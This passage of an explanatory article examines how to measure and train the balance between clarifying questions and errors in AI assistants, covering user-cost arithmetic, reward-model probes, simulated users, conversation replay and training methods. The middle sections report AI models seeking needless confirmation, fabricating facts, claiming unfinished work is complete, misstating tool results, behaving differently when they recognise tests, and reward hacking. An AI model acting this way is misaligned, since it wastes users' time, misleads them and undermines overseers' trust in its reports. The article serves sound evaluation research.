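To notice a trade this small, a team has to count questions and errors on the same requests and convert both into one unit. Suppose it gives the same 1,000 requests to three models. A question takes the user 1 minute, an error takes 12, and every request ends in an answer, right or wrong:

| Model | Questions | Errors | Total user cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 90 | 150 + 1,080 = 1,230 minutes |
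| B | 40 | 160 | 40 + 1,920 = 1,960 minutes |
| C | 700 | 60 | 700 + 720 = 1,420 minutes |

Model A takes up the least of users' time, but a team that counted only questions would pick B, and a team that counted only errors would pick C.

The ranking depends on how many minutes each question and each error is assumed to take. At one minute per question, B asks 110 fewer questions than A and makes 70 more errors, so it is better than A only if an error takes less than 110/70, or about 1.6 minutes. C asks 550 more questions than A and makes 30 fewer errors, so it is better than A only if an error takes more than about 18 minutes.

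A's lead over B is therefore safe for most kinds of work, but its lead over C is not. If a question takes 30 seconds instead of a minute, C takes 1,070 minutes of users' time and A takes 1,155. Chance could also change the ranking. With 1,000 requests per model, the 95% interval for the difference between 90 and 60 errors runs from about 7 to 53, and if the true difference were 53, C would be the better model even at a minute per question. It makes sense to report the range of time estimates over which each model wins, not just the winner.

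### Errors per attempted answer

Many assistants can also decline a request or hand the job back, so the model affects how many answers are counted. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 requests are easy and 200 are hard. Model D attempts all of them and gets 5% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones wrong, for 140 errors, or 14% of its answers. Model E would get 8% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones wrong, but it hands back every hard request, so it makes 64 errors in 800 answers, or 8%. E looks much better when measured by errors per attempted answer, although it is worse at both kinds of request.

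Dividing by all 1,000 requests doesn't fix this, because it still leaves out the time of the 200 users who got nothing. The comparison depends on how long those users need to do the job themselves. If they need 10 minutes each, users spend 2,768 minutes in total with E and 1,680 with D. If they need only 4 minutes each, the total with E falls to 1,568, so handing the work back was the better policy.

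A team needs to count the requests the model got right, got wrong and did not do, which should add up to all requests, as well as the questions it asked. In a test environment, the team can also make the model attempt the requests it handed back. If E gets 60% of those wrong, an attempt takes an average of 7.2 minutes of the user's time, which is worse than doing a 4-minute job by hand but better than doing a 10-minute one.

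### Pairs of replies that differ in one feature

A team can test the reward model first, because scoring replies takes much less compute than training on the scores. Ordinary comparisons are poorly suited to this test. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two answers about the function of mitochondria. A reward model gives 1.23 to the correct, short answer and −0.92 to the wrong, long one. The ranking is right, but the scores don't show whether the reward model responded to the mistake or to the length.

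Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem by rewriting replies so that only one feature changed. To test the trade-off between friction and errors, a team could compare two replies matched in length and tone, one asking a clarifying question and the other reporting a completed action. They would score both replies twice, once with two Annas in the user's calendar and once with one. The question should score higher when there are two Annas, and the report should score higher when there is one. If the report scores higher both times, training on this reward will encourage the model to ask too rarely.

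A user's explicit wishes should also change the ranking. Someone who writes "check with me before you change anything" wants to be asked even when the request is fairly clear. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models adapt to wishes of this general kind. For each of 1,097 tasks, they generated four replies in different styles and wrote a prompt to suit each reply, such as one asking for a precise legal definition and one asking for an explanation for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models ranked the suitable reply first in 49.27% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Because the replies differed in several features at once and none of the styles concerned clarifying questions, the result is a reason to test whether reward models ignore requests to be consulted, but not evidence that they do.

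A typical reward model turns a reply into a long list of numbers and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Huo and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and train a small classifier to predict a property of the reply, such as correctness, from that list. With one 7-billion-parameter reward model, the classifier distinguished correct from incorrect replies 74.5% of the time, and short from long ones 81.2% of the time. This method can reveal that a reward model has little information about correctness. It can't establish that the score uses the information, because the weighted sum may give those numbers almost no weight.

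Tests of the reward model also cover only the features that someone thought to test, and few people would have thought of premature goodbyes before Meta's experiment with hearts. Nor do the tests predict how much training will change the model's behavior. Training can greatly enlarge a small preference, so the team should record the size of the score gap as well as which response scored higher.

### Matched clear and ambiguous requests

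The team needs to test the language model itself on requests where the right behaviour is known. It can write each request in two versions, one that makes clear which Anna the user means and one that doesn't, and record the intended action for both. It then counts the model's questions separately for each version.

Counting questions on ambiguous and clear requests separately is important because two models can ask equally often overall but differ in when they ask. Suppose one model asks a clarifying question on 80% of ambiguous requests and 10% of clear ones, while another asks on 45% of each. On a test with equal numbers of both, each model asks 45% of the time, but the second is no more likely to ask when a request is ambiguous. If only 5% of requests in real use are ambiguous, the first model asks on 13.5% of all requests, while the second still asks on 45%.

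Because the team knows the intended action, it can also score guesses. A model that usually guesses right on a request meant to be ambiguous may have found a clue in the context that the test's writers overlooked, which would mean the request wasn't ambiguous. Some of the code-repair tasks in *LHAW* were like this.

Matched requests don't measure how often real users make ambiguous requests or how serious a mistake is for them. They are also better suited to tasks with one checkable answer than to requests such as advice on a quarrel.

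### Simulated users

Large tests usually rely on a user simulator to answer the model's questions, so the results depend on how closely the simulator resembles people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured this on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves customers of an airline and a shop. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks, always with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

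People wrote less and revealed less than GPT-4o did. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29% of people's messages and 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. As the customer, GPT-4o supplied the details in full sentences and finished in 3 turns, while a person supplied them in fragments, only when the agent asked, and needed 8 turns.

These differences distort measurements of the trade-off. A simulator that volunteers details leaves fewer gaps in the request, so guessing looks safer than it is. If the simulator also answers every question patiently, questions look less burdensome for users than they are. There is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out.

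The real gap may be wider than the measured one. The participants were playing a role and had no purifier to return. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also used a language model to discard low-quality conversations, partly based on whether the participant had made a reasonable effort to complete the task. That filter may have removed people who gave up in annoyance, who are the most important people to include when measuring friction.

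After each task, the participants reported whether the agent had asked too few or too many questions and how much effort the answers took, which measures friction directly. Simulators are also a weak substitute for people here. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey, its ratings for willingness to use the agent again averaged 0.83 points higher than people's on a five-point scale.

The results of the benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, also differed from people's judgments. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. Some of those conversations probably reached acceptable solutions that the check didn't allow for, since earlier audits had found faults in the benchmark. But the participants judged from the conversation and the steps the agent displayed, so they may also have missed real errors. A team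 that finds such a disagreement has to examine a sample of cases before it can report an error rate.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that switching simulators raised an agent's success rate on shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. A team that switches simulators between two versions of its model could mistake an increase of that size for progress.

They also compared simulated users with real ones on 18 tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated user averaged 50%. With participants in the United States, it averaged 45.2%. The gap was larger at some levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with people 39% of the time. Part of the difference on the always-failed tasks is probably an artefact,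 because tasks were sorted by difficulty using only five attempts each. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so the agent would have succeeded on some of these tasks in a rerun with the same simulator.

An average over users can hide differences between groups. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's results were also further from those of the African American Vernacular English speakers, so a team relying on it would misjudge the agent's performance more for that group.

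Adjusting the simulator's instructions doesn't reliably help. On 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and express uncertainty. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and the simulator's overall match with people got worse.

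A team could check its simulator before trusting it, but the checks can miss faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users and applied the evaluation methods of three earlier studies. Each method caught five or six. One of the faults was an instruction to approve work despite errors or missing requirements, and the combined scores of these methods were better for simulators with that instruction than for normal ones. This is about the worst fault here, because a model that trains with such a user isn't penalised for its mistakes.

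Their own set of measures caught all ten faults, but this is less impressive because they built it after finding the gaps in the others and counted a fault as caught if any one measure dropped. When only 10 to 50% of the simulated users approved broken work, the measures that compare whole groups of users could tell the faulty group from a sound one no better than chance.

One of these measures compares how much more often users react negatively after an agent's error than at other times:

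$$\Delta = P(\text{negative} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{negative} \mid \text{no error}), \qquad \text{score} = 100\left(1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{sim}} - \Delta_{\text{real}}|}{2}\right)$$

Both probabilities leave out neutral reactions. The idea is good, but the scale can give a poor simulator a high score. Suppose real users react negatively to 60% of errors and to 20% of other replies, while simulated users react negatively to 30% and 20%. The simulator is then a quarter as sensitive to errors as people are (0.1 against 0.4), but it still scores 85 out of 100. The measure also covers only execution errors that appear in the agent's output, such as a failed command, so it misses mistakes like moving the wrong Anna's call, which produces no error message.

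### Varying one reward and watching the checkpoints

A team can find out which part of training made a model ask too much or too little by training several versions that differ only in the weight of one reward, as Meta did with its reward for heart reactions. Suppose the team raises the penalty for each question twice and tests every version on 1,000 requests. The first increase removes 200 questions and adds 5 errors, which saves users a net 140 minutes. The second removes another 60 questions but adds 10 errors, which loses them a net 60 minutes, so the team should stop after the first increase.

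Each setting needs several training runs, because two runs with the same setting can differ by a few errors per thousand requests. Varying one weight can miss harmful combinations, like the one OpenAI suspects in its April 2025 update. A team should therefore also test the exact mixture it plans to use for the release.

During a training run, developers can track the share of requests that end in a question, a refusal or a completed action at each checkpoint. Cursor's chart of the edit percentage is one example. The counts should include replies that training discards, because the reward did not account for Composer's broken tool calls when they were discarded.

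The trade-off is easier to detect when every model is tested on the same requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at weekly rates of unwanted behaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from what users asked, and some possibly from changes to the model's standing instructions. A jump in how often a model asks questions on live traffic may therefore have nothing to do with training.

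Even when the requests are fixed, a change in one of these rates is only a reason to investigate further. Moving from model B to model A nearly quadruples the number of questions, which would look like Composer's drift on a chart, but it saves users 730 minutes.

### Replaying past conversations

Another weakness of test requests is that models can often recognise them. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used a detector based on GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, along with 5.38% of real conversations. A model that asks careful questions when a request looks like a test may not ask them in real use.

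Their alternative is to replay real conversations:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, from users who allow this use, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another language model label each reply for a fixed list of faults, and use the resulting rates as a forecast.
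5. After release, measure the same rates in real conversations and compare.

The detector took 5.12% of the replayed conversations for tests, about the same as for real ones.

Some of the 20 faults on their list bear directly on friction and errors. "Confirmation hacking" means seeking needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. On the other side are replies that conceal uncertainty, state as fact something the model's own reasoning indicates is untrue, claim that unfinished work is complete, or misstate what a tool returned. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies for two successive models:

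| Fault | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresents completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The replay correctly forecast that needless confirmations would fall by at least half and that false statements about tools would triple. It was wrong about fabricated facts, one of the largest sources of error. It forecast that their rate would fall by about half, but the rate rose by a fifth.

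The measured rates also show why both sides of the trade-off belong in one table. Per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 saves users about 27 minutes if each needless confirmation takes a minute, but it makes about 142 more false statements about tools. If even one in fifty of those statements wastes 12 minutes of a user's time, users lose more time than they save. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't establish that OpenAI's training traded one for the other. The table also excludes honest mistakes, so its rates aren't error rates.

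Across all 20 faults, the forecasts did no better on average than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. They were more useful for faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which better engineering could reduce. They made the final forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results.

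Replay can't show whether the answer to a clarifying question would have prevented an error. It generates one reply and stops, so the user never answers, and better engineering won't remove this limitation. A labeller can still judge whether the question looks needless. The earlier part of the conversation also comes from the old model, so if that model had already asked which Anna the user meant, the new one receives the answer without having to ask.

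Agents are harder to replay because their commands change files and accounts. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. A second model, asked to pick the real continuation from a pair of one real and one imitated, chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the first model had none of these aids.

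Outsiders can use public conversations instead, though with less accuracy. With about 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. OpenAI notes on its Alignment Blog that people who volunteered their chats may have left out sensitive subjects and that usage has changed since. Replay can also only detect faults that occur in the sample. A severe failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will rarely appear in a sample of one million, and OpenAI still considers purpose-built tests better for rare but severe risks.

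### Live tests with delayed outcomes

Only data from real users can show how much a model's questions and errors burden them. Besides ratings, an A/B test should record later behavior, such as whether users reversed the action, repeated the request or repaired the result. Many errors don't lead to any such behavior, so the team also needs to contact a random sample of users after a week or have someone check the work. Complaints alone would miss users who haven't noticed the error yet.

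The comparison has to include every request from every assigned user. If the new version asks a question and the user leaves, that request counts as not done. Dropping it from the denominator would make the new version look better than it is, because the remaining users would be the patient ones with easy requests.

Collecting enough delayed outcomes is expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 5.5%, a team needs about 31,000 checked requests for each version. To detect a rise from 5% to 5.04%, which can be enough to cancel the benefit of a small reduction in friction, it needs about 4.7 million for each version. The true numbers are higher because several requests from the same user provide less information than the same number from different users. No company will check millions of answers by hand, so a realistic live test can rule out a large increase in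 errors but not a small one. To detect small increases, the team depends on the cheaper tests with known answers.

Waiting a week also misses errors that take longer to appear. Keeping a small group of users on the old version for several months would catch some of them. But people adapt over that time. They may learn to write clearer requests, which helps, or stop giving the assistant difficult work, which lowers its error rate without making the assistant any better.

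### Reward hacking, lack of skill or a design choice

When a model guesses too often, a team can test whether its errors come from missing information or a lack of skill by adding the missing detail to each request and running it again. Suppose a tuned model guesses on 100 ambiguous requests and gets 50 wrong. If it still gets 45 wrong with the detail added, it mostly lacks the skill to do the task, and asking would have helped little. If it gets only 5 wrong, it can do the task and was missing information.

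The team can next test whether the model can detect its own uncertainty by asking it, separately, how likely each guess is to be right. If it answers "about 50%" and guesses anyway, it can detect the ambiguity but doesn't act on it. An answer of "95%" means the model is badly calibrated, which is also a lack of skill, although tuning may have caused it.

Evidence of reward hacking has to come from the training. Under the test Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, a model is hacking its reward if tuning raised both the reward and the total burden on users for the same requests. A further check is to retrain the same model on the same data with a corrected reward. If it then starts asking questions where it should, the old reward, not a lack of skill, caused its earlier failure to ask.

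A model's written reasoning can sometimes tell the explanations apart more quickly. OpenAI's category of fabricated facts counts only cases where the model's reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue, so it excludes errors made from ignorance. But this doesn't show which part of training taught the model to make the claim. Williams and colleagues also warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

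If a behaviour was a design choice, there should be evidence of that choice from before the release, ideally a document, and the behaviour should stay within the choice's limits. If the pharmacy's assistant confirms every dose but also asks for confirmation before stating the opening hours, the choice to confirm doses doesn't explain the second behaviour, and the team should re-examine the reward.

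People outside the company can add missing details to a request and ask a model for its confidence, which often lets them rule out a lack of skill. They can seldom tell reward hacking from a deliberate choice, because they usually can't compare the model with its reference model, retrain it with another reward or read the company's internal documents.

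## Which changes to training reduce the trade-off?

Developers can retrain a model that guesses or asks questions too often by changing how people judge replies, how much of a conversation the score covers, what the reward measures, or how strongly training optimizes for the reward. A change that reduces guessing can easily cause needless questions, and vice versa, so developers need to test each change for both problems.

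### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

The method in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* lets annotators answer each clarifying question before they judge it:

1. The model writes several replies to the same request. In the experiment these were six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Each annotator answers every clarifying question according to what she meant by the request.
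3. The model uses her reply to give her a final answer.
4. She checks whether it is the answer she wanted.
5. Each of the original replies scores the share of annotators who ended up with the right answer. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
6. DPO trains the model on the resulting comparisons.

Scoring each response by the share of annotators it satisfies avoids the earlier problem with votes, where a guess that was right for nine users in ten beat the question by nine votes to one. Here the guess scores 90% and a question that settles the matter scores 100%. But this method takes almost no account of the time users spend answering questions. It prefers a question that helps one user in a hundred to a direct answer, although the other 99 gain nothing from answering it. If a question takes 1 minute and an error takes 12, a question should have to satisfy at least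 8.3 percentage points more users than the direct answer. A developer could subtract that margin from the question's score before comparing the two.

Zhang, Knox and Choi tested the method without hiring annotators. They took factual questions for which several people had already recorded answers, and a language model played one user for each distinct answer. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that compares the answers the model gave with the answers the users wanted. One turn means a direct answer, and two turns mean a question first:

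| Training | Turns | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, example questions only | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, two-turn preferences | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, examples only | 1.12–1.43 | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses, two-turn preferences | 1.56–1.61 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

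The fairest comparison is between the models that always ask, because their users answer the same number of questions. Among these models, training on two-turn preferences gave scores 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than using the single-turn reward model, so it taught the models to ask better questions.

The models that choose between asking and answering did less well. Two-turn preferences added 44 questions per 100 requests for Llama 2, 17 for Llama 3 and 18 for Gemma. If each point of F1 is roughly one more correct answer per 100 requests, Llama 2's users spent 44 minutes on the extra questions and saved 36. Llama 3's users also lost time, spending 17 minutes and saving 11, while Gemma's users spent 18 and saved 52. Llama 2's choice to ask or answer agreed with people's labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a random choice at the same rate. It was further above chance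 at recognising clear requests that it could answer correctly (61.9%, compared with 55.4%).

The simulated users may also have been too helpful, because they knew the right answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi discarded replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still have included hints. On unambiguous questions, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked a clarifying question first. The researchers take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. Hints could also explain the gain, and a real person who asks a factual question usually can't provide any.

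The method would be expensive with real annotators, because six questions and five annotators make 30 short conversations for a single request. It also works only if annotators recognise the right answer when they see it. The hindsight judgements that Liang and colleagues collected cover more errors, because they are made after the outcome is known.

### Keeping the size of the difference

Comparisons discard how much better one conversation was than another. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, keep that information. (The first version had the title *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*.) They collect complete conversations, score each one, and fine-tune the model to imitate all of them in proportion to their scores:

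$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) \Big]$$

Here $r$ is the score of the whole conversation, $a_t$ is the model's message at turn $t$, and $h_t$ is everything before it. A conversation that scores 0.9 has three times the weight of one that scores 0.3, and a question early in the conversation gets part of the credit for the final answer. A second version subtracts the average score for the same task from $r$, so that training makes worse-than-average conversations less likely. If the scores measured minutes saved, the 11 minutes a question saves one user would outweigh the one minute it takes from each of nine others, and the model would learn to ask.

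But the results on clarifying questions are weak. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters held three-step conversations with a simulated teacher. Its share of correct answers rose from 10% to between 24 and 28% on one science test and from 6% to between 24 and 26% on another. The best competing methods reached 20% and 14%. The margins of error imply only 50 questions per test, so the difference between 28% and 20% is four questions. Both tests normally offer four options, so random guessing would have scored about 25% if the model saw them.

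It is also unclear whether the reward produced the gain. Training was supposed to raise a score given by GPT-4o, but the untrained model had the highest GPT-4o score on both tests. When the teacher only encouraged the model to think harder, a model trained the same way reached at least 65% on the first test and 91% on the second. These questions evidently contained enough information already, so we can learn little from them about requests that don't. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human evaluation.

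### Scoring the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating what may follow it. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, and the conversation continues for up to two more turns. They repeat this three times for each candidate reply and average the results of

$$R = \text{success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{interactivity}$$

Success measures the final result, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. The second term penalizes the text the user has to read and write. A language model grades interactivity from 0 to 1.

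In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which she didn't ask for. The trained model first asks about her preferences. A judge that saw only these two replies rated the untrained model's code more helpful. Scored on success alone, both replies got zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the conversation was simulated for two more turns, the question scored much higher.

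The reward still penalizes questions only lightly. For code and mathematics, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so a question and answer totalling 60 tokens lose 0.03 points. Even without the interactivity term, such a question increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than 3 percentage points. The penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens, and the trained model's mathematical conversations averaged about 2,370, so a late question may have added no penalty. The interactivity term also rewards questions, since the published grading instructions reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions".

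Wu and colleagues compared their trained Llama model with the original model and with the original instructed to ask clarifying questions. The best-known variant, trained by DPO on new conversations produced during training, solved 16.5% of the mathematical problems, compared with 11.0% for the original and 12.5% for the original with instructions. Its conversations were also shorter than those of either baseline, so users had less to read as well as fewer errors on this task, though the model still failed most of the time.

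In a separate test on questions about short stories, training raised the share of ambiguous questions on which the model asked for clarification from 16% to 53%, but it also raised the share for clear questions from 10% to 28%. If a guess at an ambiguous request is right half the time, an error takes 12 minutes and a clarifying question takes 1, each extra question saves 5 minutes on average on an ambiguous request and wastes 1 on a clear one. At the measured rates, training would then save users time only if more than about 9% of their requests were ambiguous.

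Unlike the other experiments described so far, Wu and colleagues' work included a study with people. Each of the 201 participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Participants spent 10.4% less time with the trained model than with the original and 15.6% less than with the instructed one. Some found the instructed model repetitive. Of the trained model's users, 56.9% gave their document one of the top ratings, compared with 39.3% of the original's users, which Wu and colleagues report as a 17.6% rise in satisfaction.

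This is good evidence that a model can ask more questions and still save people time, at least in writing, where users have to work out what they want anyway. It is weak evidence about errors, because nobody checked the documents for mistakes and the writers rated their own. The study may also understate how much the questions annoy users, because participants were paid a fixed amount, had to complete at least eight exchanges, and were told to answer the assistant's questions. Even so, one participant complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

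### Separate rewards for success and effort

Instead of looking further ahead, a developer can charge for each demand on the user. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, start from the simplest version:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R - w\,U]$$

$R$ is the reward for the task, $U$ is the number of actions that involve the user, and $w$ is the penalty for each of those actions. The best achievable combinations of $R$ and $U$ form a Pareto frontier, on which an agent can't solve more tasks without involving the user more. When Yao and colleagues raised $w$, the agent involved the user less but also solved fewer tasks. They think the reward was too sparse, penalising the agent for turning to the user without teaching it how to find things out by itself.

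They therefore set $w$ to zero and developed Behavioral Agentic Optimization (BAO). The agent first imitates examples, written with GPT-4o, of tracking hypotheses, revising them and planning the remaining turns. Reinforcement learning then adds small penalties for specific behaviors, such as going to the user twice in a row without gathering information in between.

In one test, the agent has to work out a hidden formula with four variables. It can try out inputs, and it can submit an answer to the user, who tells it whether the answer is right. The table compares BAO with UserRL, an earlier training method, on a model with 4 billion parameters:

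| Training | Solved with one submission | Solved with up to two | Solved within 15 turns | Share of actions involving the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL | 24.4% | 41.0% | 52.6% | 37.6% |
| BAO | 26.9% | 53.5% | 69.2% | 21.5% |
| BAO without the examples | 24.4% | 37.2% | 47.4% | 24.8% |
| BAO without the penalties | 33.3% | 46.2% | 71.8% | 37.6% |

BAO improved both sides of the trade-off, since its agent solved more tasks with any given number of submissions and turned to the user less often. The examples account for much of this, because adding them to the penalties improved every measure. On this task, the penalties alone cut the user's share of actions by 16 points but also reduced solved tasks by 2.6 points. Making the penalty for consecutive submissions ten times as large also lowered both, taking the user's share from 24.2% to 20.6% and solved tasks from 73.1% to 66.7%. On the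 other two tasks, a guessing game and a riddle, the full method did better on both measures than the version without penalties.

GPT-5, without any of this training, solved 74.4% of the formula tasks and involved the user in 13.7% of its actions. Using a more capable model may therefore reduce the trade-off more than improving the reward does.

The main weakness is that the measure of effort counts submitted answers but not clarifying questions. In the guessing game and the riddle, the agent can ask yes-or-no questions, but Yao and colleagues classify these as interactions with the environment. An agent that asked a dozen questions and submitted one answer would seem to demand very little of the user. The measure is also a share of the agent's actions, not a total, so two submissions count as 40% of five actions but 20% of ten, though the user does the same work. Language models or fixed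 rules played every user, so these results show how to discourage repeated guessing, but not yet how to make an assistant less tiresome to a person.

Separate rewards can still work, even though the simple penalty failed. Sun and colleagues succeeded with one that penalized burdensome questions and gave a small bonus for easy ones. Cursor also repaired Composer by changing the reward.

### Pursuing the reward less hard

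A developer can also keep a faulty reward and use the KL penalty to limit how far training exploits it. In the example where 60% of raters prefer the guess about Anna, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 reduces guessing from 98% to 60%. A still larger $\beta$ brings it closer to the reference model's 50%, but no value takes it below 50%, because the reward is still higher for the guess than for the question. The penalty also limits what the model learns from correct preferences. If 60% of raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, the same increase in $\beta$ also reduces correct answers to 60%.

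Reward shaping changes the scale of the reward before training uses it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose

$$r_{\text{shaped}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of a reply from the reference model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the result is the probability that a rater would prefer the new reply to the reference reply. It can't exceed 1, so large rewards stop being worth chasing. A reply that beats the reference by 4 points gets 0.982, and one that beats it by 6 gets 0.998. Finding a trick worth another two points of raw reward therefore gains the model almost nothing.

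Suppose the reference reply to the request about Anna has the same reward as the question. The question then gets 0.5 and the guess 0.6. At $\beta = 0.1$, this gap of 0.1 makes the tuned model guess 73% of the time instead of 98%. But $\sigma$ always rises with the reward, so the guess still scores higher than the question even when the question would be better for the user.

The experiments fit this. Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its replies with the starting model's, correcting for length. After one pass through the data, the model trained on unshaped rewards won 0.1% of comparisons, and the one trained on shaped rewards won 70.8%. But at their best points during training, the unshaped model won 70.5% and the shaped one 69.4%. As Fu and colleagues say, shaping prevented a collapse but did not produce a better model. With GRPO,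 another reinforcement-learning method, they saw no reward hacking even without shaping.

They value the method because it leaves more time to stop training before the model gets worse. To use that time, a developer needs a way to measure the harm. DeepSeek-V3 could detect the collapse, but a judge without access to the user's calendar wouldn't detect a gradual increase in wrong guesses about Anna.

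One advantage of limiting optimisation over using bonuses and penalties is that it slows a drift towards asking questions as much as a drift towards guessing. It is therefore a sensible precaution when a developer doesn't yet know which way the reward is biased.

### Who should set the price of a question?

Every reward that counts both success and effort sets a penalty for asking questions, even if nobody chose it deliberately. In *Clarification as Supervision* (2025), one model describes a picture to another, which has to answer a question about it. The pair earns 1 point for a correct answer straight away, 0.7 for a correct answer after a clarification and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, an assistant whose questions always settled the matter would ask only when its guess was less than 70% likely to be right. If a question takes the user 1 minute and an error takes her 12, the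 threshold should be 92%. When its guess was 80% likely to be right, the assistant would skip the question, saving the user 1 minute but losing her an average of 2.4 minutes through errors.

A bonus for asking clarifying questions encourages the assistant to ask too many. If success earns 1 point and each question earns 0.05, the assistant scores highest by asking even when it is certain what the user meant. Limiting the bonus to one question per conversation reduces the problem, but still rewards the first needless question.

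The form of the penalty for asking questions also matters. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest, without testing it, multiplying the value of the final answer by a factor below 1 for each step, so that a model doesn't ask forever. This penalizes questions least on the tasks where the model does worst. With a factor of 0.9, a question that raises the chance of success from 35% to 40% is worth asking under this rule, because 0.9 × 40% is 36%. Yet the question saves the user only 0.6 minutes on average and takes 1 minute to answer. A fixed penalty per question avoids this problem.

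In all these cases the designers chose the penalty for asking a question. There is a good argument for letting users choose it, as Horvitz's LookOut did, because the value of a minute depends on who is answering and when. If an error loses the user 12 minutes, someone who counts a question as half a minute would want to be asked whenever the assistant is less than 96% sure, while someone who counts it as 3 minutes would want to be asked only below 75%. A developer could state a penalty in each training conversation, vary it between conversations, and penalize the model by that amount for each question. Even without such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was busy.

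A slider from "ask less" to "ask more" would be a poor way to let users set the trade-off. A user knows how much a question bothers her, but she judges how often the assistant goes wrong by the errors she has noticed. If she notices one in ten, she will probably choose too few questions, and the slider will have the same bias as a thumbs-up. It would be better to ask her only how much she values her time and to estimate the harm from errors separately, using delayed outcomes. Developers are in a better position to collect those, but they will also underestimate the harm if they track complaints about questions more closely than errors that surface weeks later.

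Some errors also harm people other than the user. If the assistant reschedules the wrong call, the client gets a confusing invitation even if the user doesn't mind fixing the mistake. How much a user values her own time is a reasonable guide to how often the assistant should check the details of her shopping list with her, but not to whether it should confirm before cancelling someone else's appointment.
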